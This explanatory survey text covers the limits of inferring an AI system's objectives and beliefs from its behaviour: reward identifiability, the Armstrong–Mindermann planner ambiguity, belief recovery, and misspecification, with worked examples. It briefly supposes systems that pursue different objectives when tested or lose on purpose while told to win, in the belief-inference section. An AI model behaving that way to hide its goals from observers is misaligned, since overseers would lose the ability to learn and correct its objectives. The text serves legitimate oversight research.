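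### New dynamics

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward function, any old and new transition rules, and any function L(s, a), there is a reward function with two properties. It differs from the true one only by redistribution under the old rule, so it fits the old behaviour perfectly. Under the new rule, its expected reward equals L(s, a) for every state and action where the two rules differ. The old behaviour therefore places essentially no constraint on the inferred reward for those states and actions.

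The proof comes down to solving two equations, which the lane can illustrate. Let x be the reward for reaching the door and y the reward for being blocked. The observer watches while the robot gets past the van with probability 0.8, and afterwards that probability falls to 0.4. The two conditions are

0.8x + 0.2y = 8 and 0.4x + 0.6y = L.

For every L, there is a solution with x = 12 − L/2 and y = 2L − 8. The true rewards, 10 and 0, correspond to L = 4, and the alternative rewards, 7.5 and 10, correspond to L = 9. An observer who settled on the alternative would calculate that the lane is now worth 17.6 from the depot and predict that the robot will take it. But the lane is actually worth 7.83, so an optimal robot switches to the ring road.

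Skalse and Abate give an example in which the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to go right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each landing average 1, and so do rewards of −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Once the floor is dry and the robot always goes straight, going right earns 1 under the first set of rewards and −1 under the second.

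They also prove that even a tiny change in the transition rule allows the inferred reward function to be as wrong as their measure of distance permits. This is a worst case, and it can require extreme rewards. If the chance of getting past the van falls only from 0.8 to 0.79, an expected reward of 9 requires x = −12 and y = 88. If the observer has good reason to think that both rewards lie between 0 and 10, the observer can narrow the expected reward at 0.79 to between 7.9 and 8.025, which leaves hardly any ambiguity. At 0.4, the same limits allow anything from 4 to 9, and an optimal robot takes the lane if the expected reward is above 4.14. Such background knowledge therefore protects against small changes much better than against large ones.

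The theorem also requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If each reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but the inferred objective is still not safe to transfer, because the formula from Cao and colleagues contains the old transition rule. In the two-state world, suppose the door from s to t starts to stick and opens only half the time. If the robot earns 9 for each attempt, it can keep pushing, come back whenever it gets through, and start again. This is worth about 31, whereas staying in s is still worth 0, so a reward table that used to make all behaviour equally good now strongly favours pushing the door. If the robot earns 9 only when it gets through, every course of action from s is still worth 0, because potential shaping on completed moves cancels out under any dynamics.

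It doesn't cancel out under a different discount rate. At a rate of 0.5, going from s to t and staying there earns 9 and then loses 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, for a total of 8. At 0.89 the total is only 0.91, but multiplying the whole table by 100 would fit the original behaviour equally well and raise the total to 91. Skalse and Abate prove that a new discount rate can make the inferred reward function as wrong as new dynamics can, except in worlds where actions never affect what happens next.

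Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by *normalisation*, which means fixing some of the rewards in advance, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to 0 in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to fixing any weighted average of the rewards in each state. Either way, exactly one reward function remains, but it is the true one only if the assumption is true, and behaviour in a single environment can't test that. If waiting has a negative reward for the robot and the observer has set it to 0, predictions for a new environment may be wrong. According to the same paper, the method behind the simulated ant that learned to crawl on two legs also needs strong conditions to recover a reward function, such as rewards that depend only on the state and transitions that involve no chance.

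### Watching in several environments

A second environment can supply the missing information. If the observer learned that the expected reward for driving on through the lane was 8 at a probability of 0.8 and 4 at a probability of 0.4, only x = 10 and y = 0 would fit both. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that if a human and a robot share only one environment, the ambiguity remains even in the cooperative setting of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where the human can deliberately teach the robot.

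Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes an optimal system's behaviour in any environment, so they treat it as a change of units. Experiments can remove all other ambiguity. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. By moving the walls, the observer can find out whether y attracts the agent at all, and then how long the route to x must become before the agent settles for y instead.

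In Amin and Singh's method, an observer that can impose any transition rule needs few experiments to estimate an agent's rewards. The observer first gives the agent choices between staying in one state and moving to another, and tests many pairs in each experiment. A knockout tournament of these choices finds the best state, and another finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 20 are enough.

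Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the agent is optimal, that its rewards depend only on the state, and that the observer sees its whole policy each time. Few observers can also change the environment's transition rules, so Amin and Singh consider one who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Always picking the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions works nearly as well as the best possible strategy. They tested this rule on a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 on some square. Using the rule to choose a series of mazes was effective at recovering the rewards.

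When choices are noisy, observing behaviour in two environments is often enough to infer the reward function. Cao and colleagues consider two causal-entropy planners that have the same reward function but different transition rules or discount rates. Each environment alone leaves one unknown value per state. With 100 states and 4 actions, the two together give 400 equations for 200 unknowns, which usually determine the reward function up to an added constant. They fail to do so if some other change to the rewards would leave behaviour the same in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens when shaping with one potential in the first environment has the same effect on the rewards as shaping with another potential in the second.

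In the two-state world, observing behaviour at discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5 is enough to tell the objectives apart. The reward table of 0, 9, −1 and −10 produces the same behaviour as a table of zeros at 0.9 but not at 0.5. The delivery robot's objective is harder to identify because the robot has a real choice only at the depot. The observer learns one number from each environment, the odds of the robot taking the lane rather than the ring road, but the robot's reward function contains at least five numbers. A single change to how often the van blocks the lane is therefore not enough to identify the reward function.

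The environments must also differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the rewards. In the lane, an observer who compared probabilities of 0.8 and 0.79 would have to multiply the difference between the two expected rewards by 100 to get y − x, which would also multiply any error in that difference by 100. More basically, the reward function must stay the same in both environments. An AI developer can easily run a copy of a system in a second simulated world, but if the system pursues something different there, as some of Shah and colleagues' agents might, the equations mix two objectives.

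In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the theory from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones, such as a robot arm's positions and forces. They also prove that, for rewards built from known features, four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the error. But their measure of error ignores differences between rewards that the demonstrations can't reveal, so more data from the same environment will not remove the ambiguity.

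Larian and colleagues combine several environments with several kinds of feedback. Their algorithm first picks the environments that together rule out the most reward functions, then the most useful feedback within each. With the same amount of feedback, systems taught this way performed considerably better in new environments than systems whose feedback was spread evenly. However, the algorithm is designed for a teacher who already knows the reward function. An observer investigating an unfamiliar system has to choose environments without knowing it. Amin and Singh's rule does this by selecting environments where the remaining candidate reward functions would lead to different behaviour.

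## When the observer does not know how the other system reasons

A chess program in a good position moves its queen to a square where a pawn can take it, and goes on to lose. It may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. An observer who knew the program's planner, the process that turns its objective into moves, could tell which. The theorems on hidden objectives described so far assume that the observer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write about humans, but their proofs don't depend on the observed system being human.

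### Every objective fits some planner

Their argument has four premises:

1. A system's behaviour comes from a planner working on a reward function. If the planner is p, the reward function R and the policy π, then p(R) = π.
2. The observer sees only the policy.
3. For any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.
4. The observer has no other grounds for preferring one planner to another.

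It follows that behaviour alone excludes no reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann make premise 2 as generous as possible by assuming that the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the system would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Premise 3 sounds strong, but its proof takes one line: a planner can ignore its reward function and always output π. For the chess program, this planner amounts to a list of every position with the move the program makes there. The planner gives away the queen whether the reward is for winning, for losing or for making the game last exactly 31 moves.

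New environments removed much of the ambiguity for Amin and Singh, whose observer knew that the agent was optimal. New environments don't help here, because the unknown planner also determines what the system does in them. Suppose someone enters the program in a tournament of losing chess, where the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins, and it plays brilliantly. Most people would conclude that it had been a strong player all along. That conclusion is sensible, but it relies on rejecting premise 4, because people think a planner is unlikely to be brilliant at one game and hopeless at the reverse game.

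The observer uses such opinions when applying Bayes' rule. The probability of a move under each objective is now an average over planners, weighted by how likely each planner is. Suppose the chances of giving away the queen in this position are as follows.

| Planner | Trying to win | Trying to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.1% | 90% |
| Weak | 10% | 30% |

Suppose also that only one program in a hundred tries to lose. If the observer believes that 99% of programs are strong, then after seeing the move it should assign a probability of 82% to this program trying to lose. If it believes that 99% are weak, the probability should be 3%. The move and the starting probabilities of the objectives are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the observer's belief about how many programs are strong.

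An observer who wants to help the system has no safe option either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the observer does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit a system's behaviour, an observer can prefer the simplest, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the data. A list of the move a chess program makes in every position seems far more complicated than "it tries to win but looks only two moves ahead". Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. An observer who applies Occam's razor this way halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit.

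The list turns out not to be complicated by this measure, because nobody has to write it out. Suppose the shortest program that produces the policy is 10,000 bits long. Running any compatible planner on its reward function also produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. But anyone who has the 10,000-bit program can add a few lines and get any of these *degenerate* pairs:

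| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and moves out of habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | It wants only to make the moves it makes |
| Negated greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | It hates every move it makes and always picks the one it hates most |

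All three are therefore among the simplest explanations of the behaviour. The greedy pair is the bottle cap's objective again, with a planner attached.

The true pair also has a counterpart with the opposite objective. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what p would do. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel, and describing it takes only a few extra bits. If the chess program is a strong player trying to lose, its counterpart is a player whose objective is to win but which expertly chooses moves that prevent a win.

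In the Boltzmann formula, the probabilities for a single choice depend on each action's value divided by the temperature, so reversing the signs of both the values and the temperature changes nothing. Suppose the program gives away its queen 88% of the time. If the temperature is 1, giving the queen away is worth 2 more to the program than keeping it, but if the temperature is −1, which makes worse actions more likely, keeping the queen is worth 2 more.

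Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

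### What they prove and what they conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, and that the sign-flipped pair is about as complex as the original. To conclude that Occam's razor picks the wrong explanation, they also need the reasonable pair to be substantially more complex than the minimum. The reasonable pair is the one people would accept as an account of what the system wants and where it errs. They conjecture that it is this complex, and give three arguments.

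The first argument rests on the amount of detail in human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify how much of each such price reflects preference and how much reflects bias. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the indifferent and greedy ones imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the negated one implies that every action is a mistake.

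They also argue that a reasonable pair depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many choices violate the independence axiom. People disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A pair that matches one person's judgement therefore seems to contain information about that person as well as about the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates preferences from mistakes, and have not found one.

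These arguments make it very plausible that the reasonable pair is complex. The conjecture also requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest description of the policy, and human behaviour is itself enormously complex. The shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might work by computing what they want and how they think. Each degenerate pair would then have to contain the true pair plus something extra, and even ten extra bits would make its prior probability 1,024 times lower. This is possible even if the true pair contains information that the behaviour doesn't reveal, because a short program can determine facts that its output doesn't reveal. For example, the laws of physics are far shorter than a record of actual events, yet they determine what would have happened if things had gone differently, which the record can't do.

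The conjecture is more plausible for some systems than for others. A conventional chess engine uses a search routine and a function that scores positions to generate moves for more positions than anyone could list. The shortest description of its policy almost certainly contains both the routine and the function, so the conjecture is probably false for it. A language model is much closer to the human case. It has billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows whether the shortest description of its behaviour would contain anything like an objective.

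Even for the chess engine, the observer cannot tell whether it is maximising a score or minimising the negative of that score, because both produce the same moves. One description may be a few bits shorter than the other, but which one is shorter depends on the programming language, so the difference is not evidence about the engine's objective.

The proofs also depend on the choice of language. If a language used the symbol 0 for the true pair and a million symbols for every other pair, the true pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign, add only a small number of bits. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but what counts as a small number is a matter of judgement, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.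 Building "wants" and "makes a mistake" into the language because people find these notions simple would mean deciding beforehand what counts as a mistake, which is what the observer was supposed to find out.

### Normative assumptions

The observer therefore has to make assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation could establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative*, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. One normative assumption is that the system serves its objective better than it serves the opposite, which excludes many sign-flipped pairs. Another is that the reward does not refer to the system's own policy, which excludes the greedy pair. Each leaves countless other pairs, so the observer needs many more assumptions.

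People often agree about one another's goals, which seems to contradict the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. This explains the agreement, but it gives little reason to trust those assumptions when observing an AI system. People have similar minds and can use their own as a model of someone else's, but when they all agree about a language model's objective, they may all be making the same mistake.

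Researchers have built various assumptions into their methods. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. An anonymous 2019 conference submission, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, described a method that learns the planner from data. The method assumes either that the planner is close to noisily rational or that the rewards are known for some tasks, which it can use to learn the planner. A more ambitious approach treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited computing power. This would replace a long list of biases with one principle, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice, and it would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

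Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. The problem is "easy" because the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and needs only a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. Machine learning normally progresses by making models more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a machine needs a model of the mistakes, and Christiano doubts that this is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. The exception is a narrow domain in which people are nearly rational and a simple model of their mistakes is about right. The Pittsburgh taxi study suggests that driving from one place to another is such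 a domain, but designing a city probably isn't.

Part of this difficulty disappears when the observer only wants to predict an AI system, because prediction does not require separating the system's mistakes from its objective. The separation matters again when the developer changes the planner, for example by giving the system more computing power. With ten times as long to think, a weak chess program that is trying to win should lose its queen less often, while a strong one that is trying to lose should lose the game faster. An observer can run this experiment on a program but hardly on a person. Interpreting the result still requires the normative assumption that extra thinking helps the system achieve its objective, since the theorem allows a planner that gets worse the longer it thinks. This assumption is much weaker than a complete theory of the system's errors.

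### Code and training

An observer of an AI system may also have its code, in which case premise 2 is false. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate why the code is useful. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice decides to call. On its own, her decision is consistent with two explanations. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

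Now suppose Alice is a program. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she appears to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she appears to want Bob to win. These inferences hold only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance. Philosophers call this the problem of symbol grounding.

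An observer can test the labels in a conventional chess engine. If changing the number labelled "value of queen" makes the engine start to sacrifice or protect its queen, the observer has good evidence of what the number does. A neural network has no such labels. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, warns that an internal signal that predicts some feature may merely be correlated with it. To show that the network uses the signal, researchers have to overwrite it and see whether the behaviour changes. Such tests can show what a part does, but the observer still needs a rule for deciding which parts belong to the objective and which to the planner. Steven Byrnes raised the same issue in a comment on a post by Armstrong, supposing that even a perfect model of a human brain would not help without a function that reads beliefs, preferences and biases off it.

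Knowing how developers trained a system helps less than one might expect, because training can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour, as with the blue doors. It can still show how capable the system is. A chess program that has won millions of games is unlikely to be weak, so if it gives away its queen, the observer should take more seriously the possibility that the move was deliberate. The objective itself is harder to predict from training, and Levine says a theory that could predict it would be an important advance. Christiano makes a similar point about people. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises is probably reproductive success, but that is not what anyone wants to know.

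### When only the beliefs are unknown

An observer who knows that a system maximises a particular objective may still be unable to predict it, because the system acts on its own beliefs about the world, which the observer may not know. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this case in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their observer knows the objective and assumes that the system chooses the action that scores highest under its internal model of the world, but doesn't know what that model is.

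The analysis also assumes that the system is competent where it trained. A system is *grounded* in an environment if, for each decision it could take there, its model gives the correct probabilities for everything the observer can measure. The observer wants to predict what the system will do after the environment changes. The system is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model that fits the evidence rates some alternative higher, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

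In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, and on hidden factors such as fitness, which affect blood pressure too. These are the results in the environment where the AI trained:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Half | All |
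| 0 | 60% | One third | One third |

Overall, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B, so the AI prescribes B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Will it still prescribe B?

The new drug changes nothing for the 40% whose blood pressure was 1 anyway. The other 60% have never had that blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond. The AI can't assume they would respond like the first group, because the hidden factors that gave them a different blood pressure may also change how the treatments work. Its model may therefore predict any success rate from 0% to 100% for them on either treatment. The overall success rate could then be anywhere from 20% to 80% for A and from 40% to 100% for B.

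The *preference gap* of B over A is the AI's expected success with B minus its expected success with A. Its lowest value is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The gap of A over B is lowest when A succeeds with 20% of patients and B with all of them, which gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out A only if the lowest gap of B over A were above zero, and B only if the lowest gap of A over B were above zero. Both are negative, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that match the training data exactly. In one, B succeeds with 80% of patients and A with 20%, while in the other A succeeds with 80% and B with 40%.

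The AI becomes predictable if the new condition was common enough in training. Suppose a share q of patients had a blood pressure of 1 to begin with, and responded as in the table. B's lowest possible advantage over A is then 1.5q − 1, which is positive when q exceeds two thirds. At q = 0.8, the observer could be sure that the AI would prescribe B. Watching an AI that is grounded in several environments also narrows the range.

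Less favourable assumptions widen it.

| What the observer knows | Lowest gap, B over A | Lowest gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and pursues the measured outcome | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a substitute that counts at least 90% of the patients who do well as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues something with no known relation to the measured outcome | −1 | −1 |

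Since outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a lowest gap of −1 means the observer has learned nothing. The observer also learns nothing if the AI is told that the causes of blood pressure have changed but not how, because the AI might then believe almost anything about the new patients.

An observer can't infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour, even when the environment doesn't change. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an AI considers its own decisions fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour is always compatible with the belief that its decisions are fair. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that an AI means to be unfair by this standard, or that it is close to fair.

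### Getting beliefs from behaviour when the goal is known

If the observer can set the system many different goals, it can learn a great deal about the system's beliefs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a policy and a goal to recover the system's model of the world, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to find the goal.

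An observer can offer the system a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve and see which it pursues. For example, the observer could ask the delivery robot to make 100 attempts at the lane that a van sometimes blocks. Before starting, the robot must declare either that it will get past the van more than k times or that it will do so at most k times, and it succeeds only if its declaration turns out to be correct. A robot that expects to get past 80% of the time will choose "more than k" when k is 79 and "at most k" when k is 80. By varying k, the observer can find where the robot switches, which reveals the probability it is acting on.

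Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of questioning works on any system that is competent at a wide enough range of goals. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state. If the system can handle goals with up to n steps, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here δ is the system's failure rate relative to the best possible system, so a system with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often. With P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06. If δ is 0.5 instead, the limit rises only to 0.08. If δ stays at 0.1 and the goals are extended to n = 10,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.006. A system that reliably carries out long plans must therefore be acting on an accurate model of its surroundings, whether or not anyone built one into it.

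The proof does not assume that the system is rational, only that it achieves its goals often enough. It also assumes a finite environment that the system can observe completely and whose rules stay the same. The recovered model may miss rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the permitted error is about 0.005, five times the probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that the method fails completely for a system that pursues only the immediate result of its next action, because even perfect behaviour of this kind reveals nothing about the probabilities.

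Levine explains an earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, with another medical example. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. Treatment C cures 90% of patients when the variable is 1 and none when it is 0, while treatment D works only when the variable is 0. The experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent α, and raises it until the agent changes its choice. If the agent switches at α = 0.4, then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × d, where d is the cure rate for D implied by the agent's choice, so the agent is acting as if D cures 60% of patients when the variable is 0. By repeating this procedure with many different interventions, an observer can recover a causal model of everything that bears on the agent's objective. Levine adds that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent represents such a model internally.

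Bellot and colleagues' observer can't do any of this, because it watches the medical AI only in its training environment. An observer that could test the AI with the second drug would soon find out what the AI believes about those patients.

All these methods require the observer to know the system's goal. Levine notes that an observer who doesn't know it can't separate the goal from the system's model of the world using behaviour alone, unless they make further assumptions. This was the difficulty with the robot and its old map. With a general-purpose AI system, an observer could first set tasks with known goals to recover the system's model of the world, then use that model to interpret what the system does without an assigned goal. This assumes that the system acts on the same beliefs in both stages and does its best at the tasks. For example, a strong chess program that was told to win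 but lost on purpose would seem not to know how pawns capture.

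## When the observer's assumptions are wrong

To infer an objective, an observer has to assume how the observed system plans and which objectives it might have. Either assumption can be wrong without the observer noticing, because the inference still returns an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the reward inferred under a wrong behavioural model is still well defined but might not be the system's own.

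### Measuring the error

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct model of behaviour does not guarantee that an observer will infer a nearly correct objective. In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they considered only whether two reward functions were equivalent, which treated small and large errors alike. To distinguish small errors from large ones, they needed a measure of the distance between reward functions.

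Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but leaves the ranking of policies as it was, whereas rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same step are almost equal but favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate therefore measure the distance in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, the changes that Boltzmann-rational behaviour cannot reveal.
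2. Rescale both results to length 1, unless the length is 0.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from every one that doesn't. Skalse and Abate also put unrelated reward functions at about 0.5, although the formula gives 0.71 for two that are at right angles. The measure is useful because it gives an upper limit on the harm from optimising the wrong reward function. The worst possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance.

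Skalse and Abate use this measure to work out which mistakes the Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy models tolerate. The models tolerate a mistake only if the observed system behaves exactly as the assumed planner would with a slightly different reward function. Many plausible mistakes don't meet this condition.

### Small differences in behaviour

Suppose two robots choose between left and right at a temperature of 1. Left is worth 0.002 more than right to the first robot and 0.002 less to the second, so the first turns left 50.05% of the time and the second 49.95%. Their objectives are as far apart as possible, at a distance of 1, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the observed behaviour is enough to make an observer mistake one for the other. An observer with the right behavioural model could tell them apart after several million trips, but more trips won't help if the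 model is off by that much.

Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness. A model is continuous if small enough changes in the rewards make only small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy models are both continuous. For any error the observer wants to allow for in the observed policy, however small, some pair of reward functions with a distance close to 1 will produce policies that differ by less than that error.

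An observer who thinks such faint preferences are unlikely can't exclude them by considering only reward functions above a certain size, because potential shaping can make the rewards larger without strengthening the preferences. In the two-state world described earlier, one reward table gives 0 for staying in s, 9 for moving from s to t, −1 for staying in t and −10 for moving back. At a discount rate of 0.9, this table expresses no preference. Adding 0.001 to the reward for moving to t creates a slight preference for that move, and subtracting 0.001 creates a slight preference against it. Both of the resulting tables contain large numbers and produce nearly random behaviour, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

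The theorem is less worrying if the observer only wants to predict the robot in the same setting, since a preference that hardly affects the robot's behaviour won't change the prediction much. It matters more if someone trains a strong optimiser on the inferred reward, because the optimiser will act on a weak preference as consistently as on a strong one.

### The discount rate and the dynamics

An observer can also be wrong about how much the system discounts the future. Suppose a robot in the two-state world has no preferences, so all its rewards are 0, and discounts at 0.8. It moves at random. The observer believes that the rate is 0.9, and at that rate the table of 0, 9, −1 and −10 also predicts random movement, so the observer may settle on it. But at the robot's real discount rate, going from s to t and staying there is worth

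9 − (0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 9 − 4 = 5,

while staying in s is worth 0. The observer has attributed a liking for t to a robot that wants nothing. A second robot trained on this table with a discount rate of 0.8 would go to t and stay there.

A smaller error in the discount rate can mislead the observer just as much if the potential is larger. If the true rate is 0.89, a table 5.5 times as large produces the same false liking of 5. If the robot has preferences, a large enough potential can outweigh them. Skalse and Abate prove that, wherever actions affect what comes next, this problem affects every behavioural model whose predictions potential shaping leaves unchanged. However small the error in the discount rate, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the true and inferred rewards holds in every case.

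The same result holds for the transition rule, and its proof uses redistribution. An observer with the wrong transition probabilities can infer the wrong objective even when the rewards aren't contrived. If a van blocks the delivery robot's lane so often that the robot gets past with probability 0.4, not the 0.8 the observer assumes, an optimal robot takes the ring road. The observer calculates that the lane is worth 8.78 and the ring road 8.10, and concludes that the robot's objective penalizes taking the lane by at least 0.68.

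An error in the temperature, by contrast, is harmless as long as the true temperature is constant. If the observer assumes a temperature of 1 and the true temperature is 2, every inferred reward is half the true one, and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about causal-entropy planners, whose behaviour depends only on the reward divided by the temperature. But if a robot takes more care at dangerous junctions than at safe ones, an observer who assumes one temperature will mistake the extra care for stronger preferences.

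### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these theorems concern worst cases. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of reward functions is enough to show that a model is not robust, even if the observer would infer nearly the right objective for almost every other pair. They suggest that restricting the set of reward functions may exclude the troublesome pairs. In the two-state world, for example, a limit on the size of the rewards rules out the scaled-up tables.

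A restriction can help even more in the lane. Suppose the observer knows that the robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the door, and wants to infer only whether it also incurs a penalty for entering the lane. In fact there is no penalty, and the robot chooses at a temperature of 1. If the observer believes that the robot will get past the van with probability 0.8 and the true probability is 0.79, the inferred penalty is 0.013, so a small mistake about the road causes only a small mistake about the objective. If the true probability is 0.4, the inferred penalty is 0.95.

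The experimental evidence fits this milder view. Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models of human irrationality and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Some errors also shrink over time. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) examines an observer watching a learner that is still finding out which of four options gives the most reward. When the observer misjudged the learner's initial uncertainty about one option, the observer's errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, as the learner's starting beliefs came to matter less. Errors from assuming the wrong discount rate have no such tendency to shrink, because the discount rate affects every choice the system makes.

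An observer can make better-informed assumptions about an AI system than about people. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and many psychologists doubt that people discount at a constant rate. A developer can look up the discount rate used in training and, if the system was trained in a simulator, the exact transition rule. But the trained system may not discount the future at that rate, just as it may not pursue the objective it was trained on.

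Restricting the reward functions works only if the true reward function satisfies the restriction, as Skalse and Abate note. An observer who rules out the true function has replaced one wrong assumption with another.

### An objective missing from the list

Suppose the robot's parcel is for customer C, who lives further along A's road, but the observer has considered only A and B. After three left turns, the observer gives A a probability of 0.998. The robot then drives past A's door. Suppose that from there on, turning back is worth 2 more than driving on for a robot bound for either A or B. Either robot would then drive on with probability 0.119, and since Bayes' rule only compares candidates with one another, A's probability stays at 0.998. It stays there after a second and a third move in the same direction, although a robot bound for A would make all three moves only about once in 590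 attempts.

The observer therefore has to check whether even the best candidate fits well. It can do this by reserving some probability for "none of these", an option under which every move is a coin toss. If that probability starts at 1%, it falls to 0.4% after the three left turns, then rises to 21% after three moves beyond A's door and 83% after five. The observer could not have discovered the mistake before A's door, because until then the robot moved just as a robot bound for A would.

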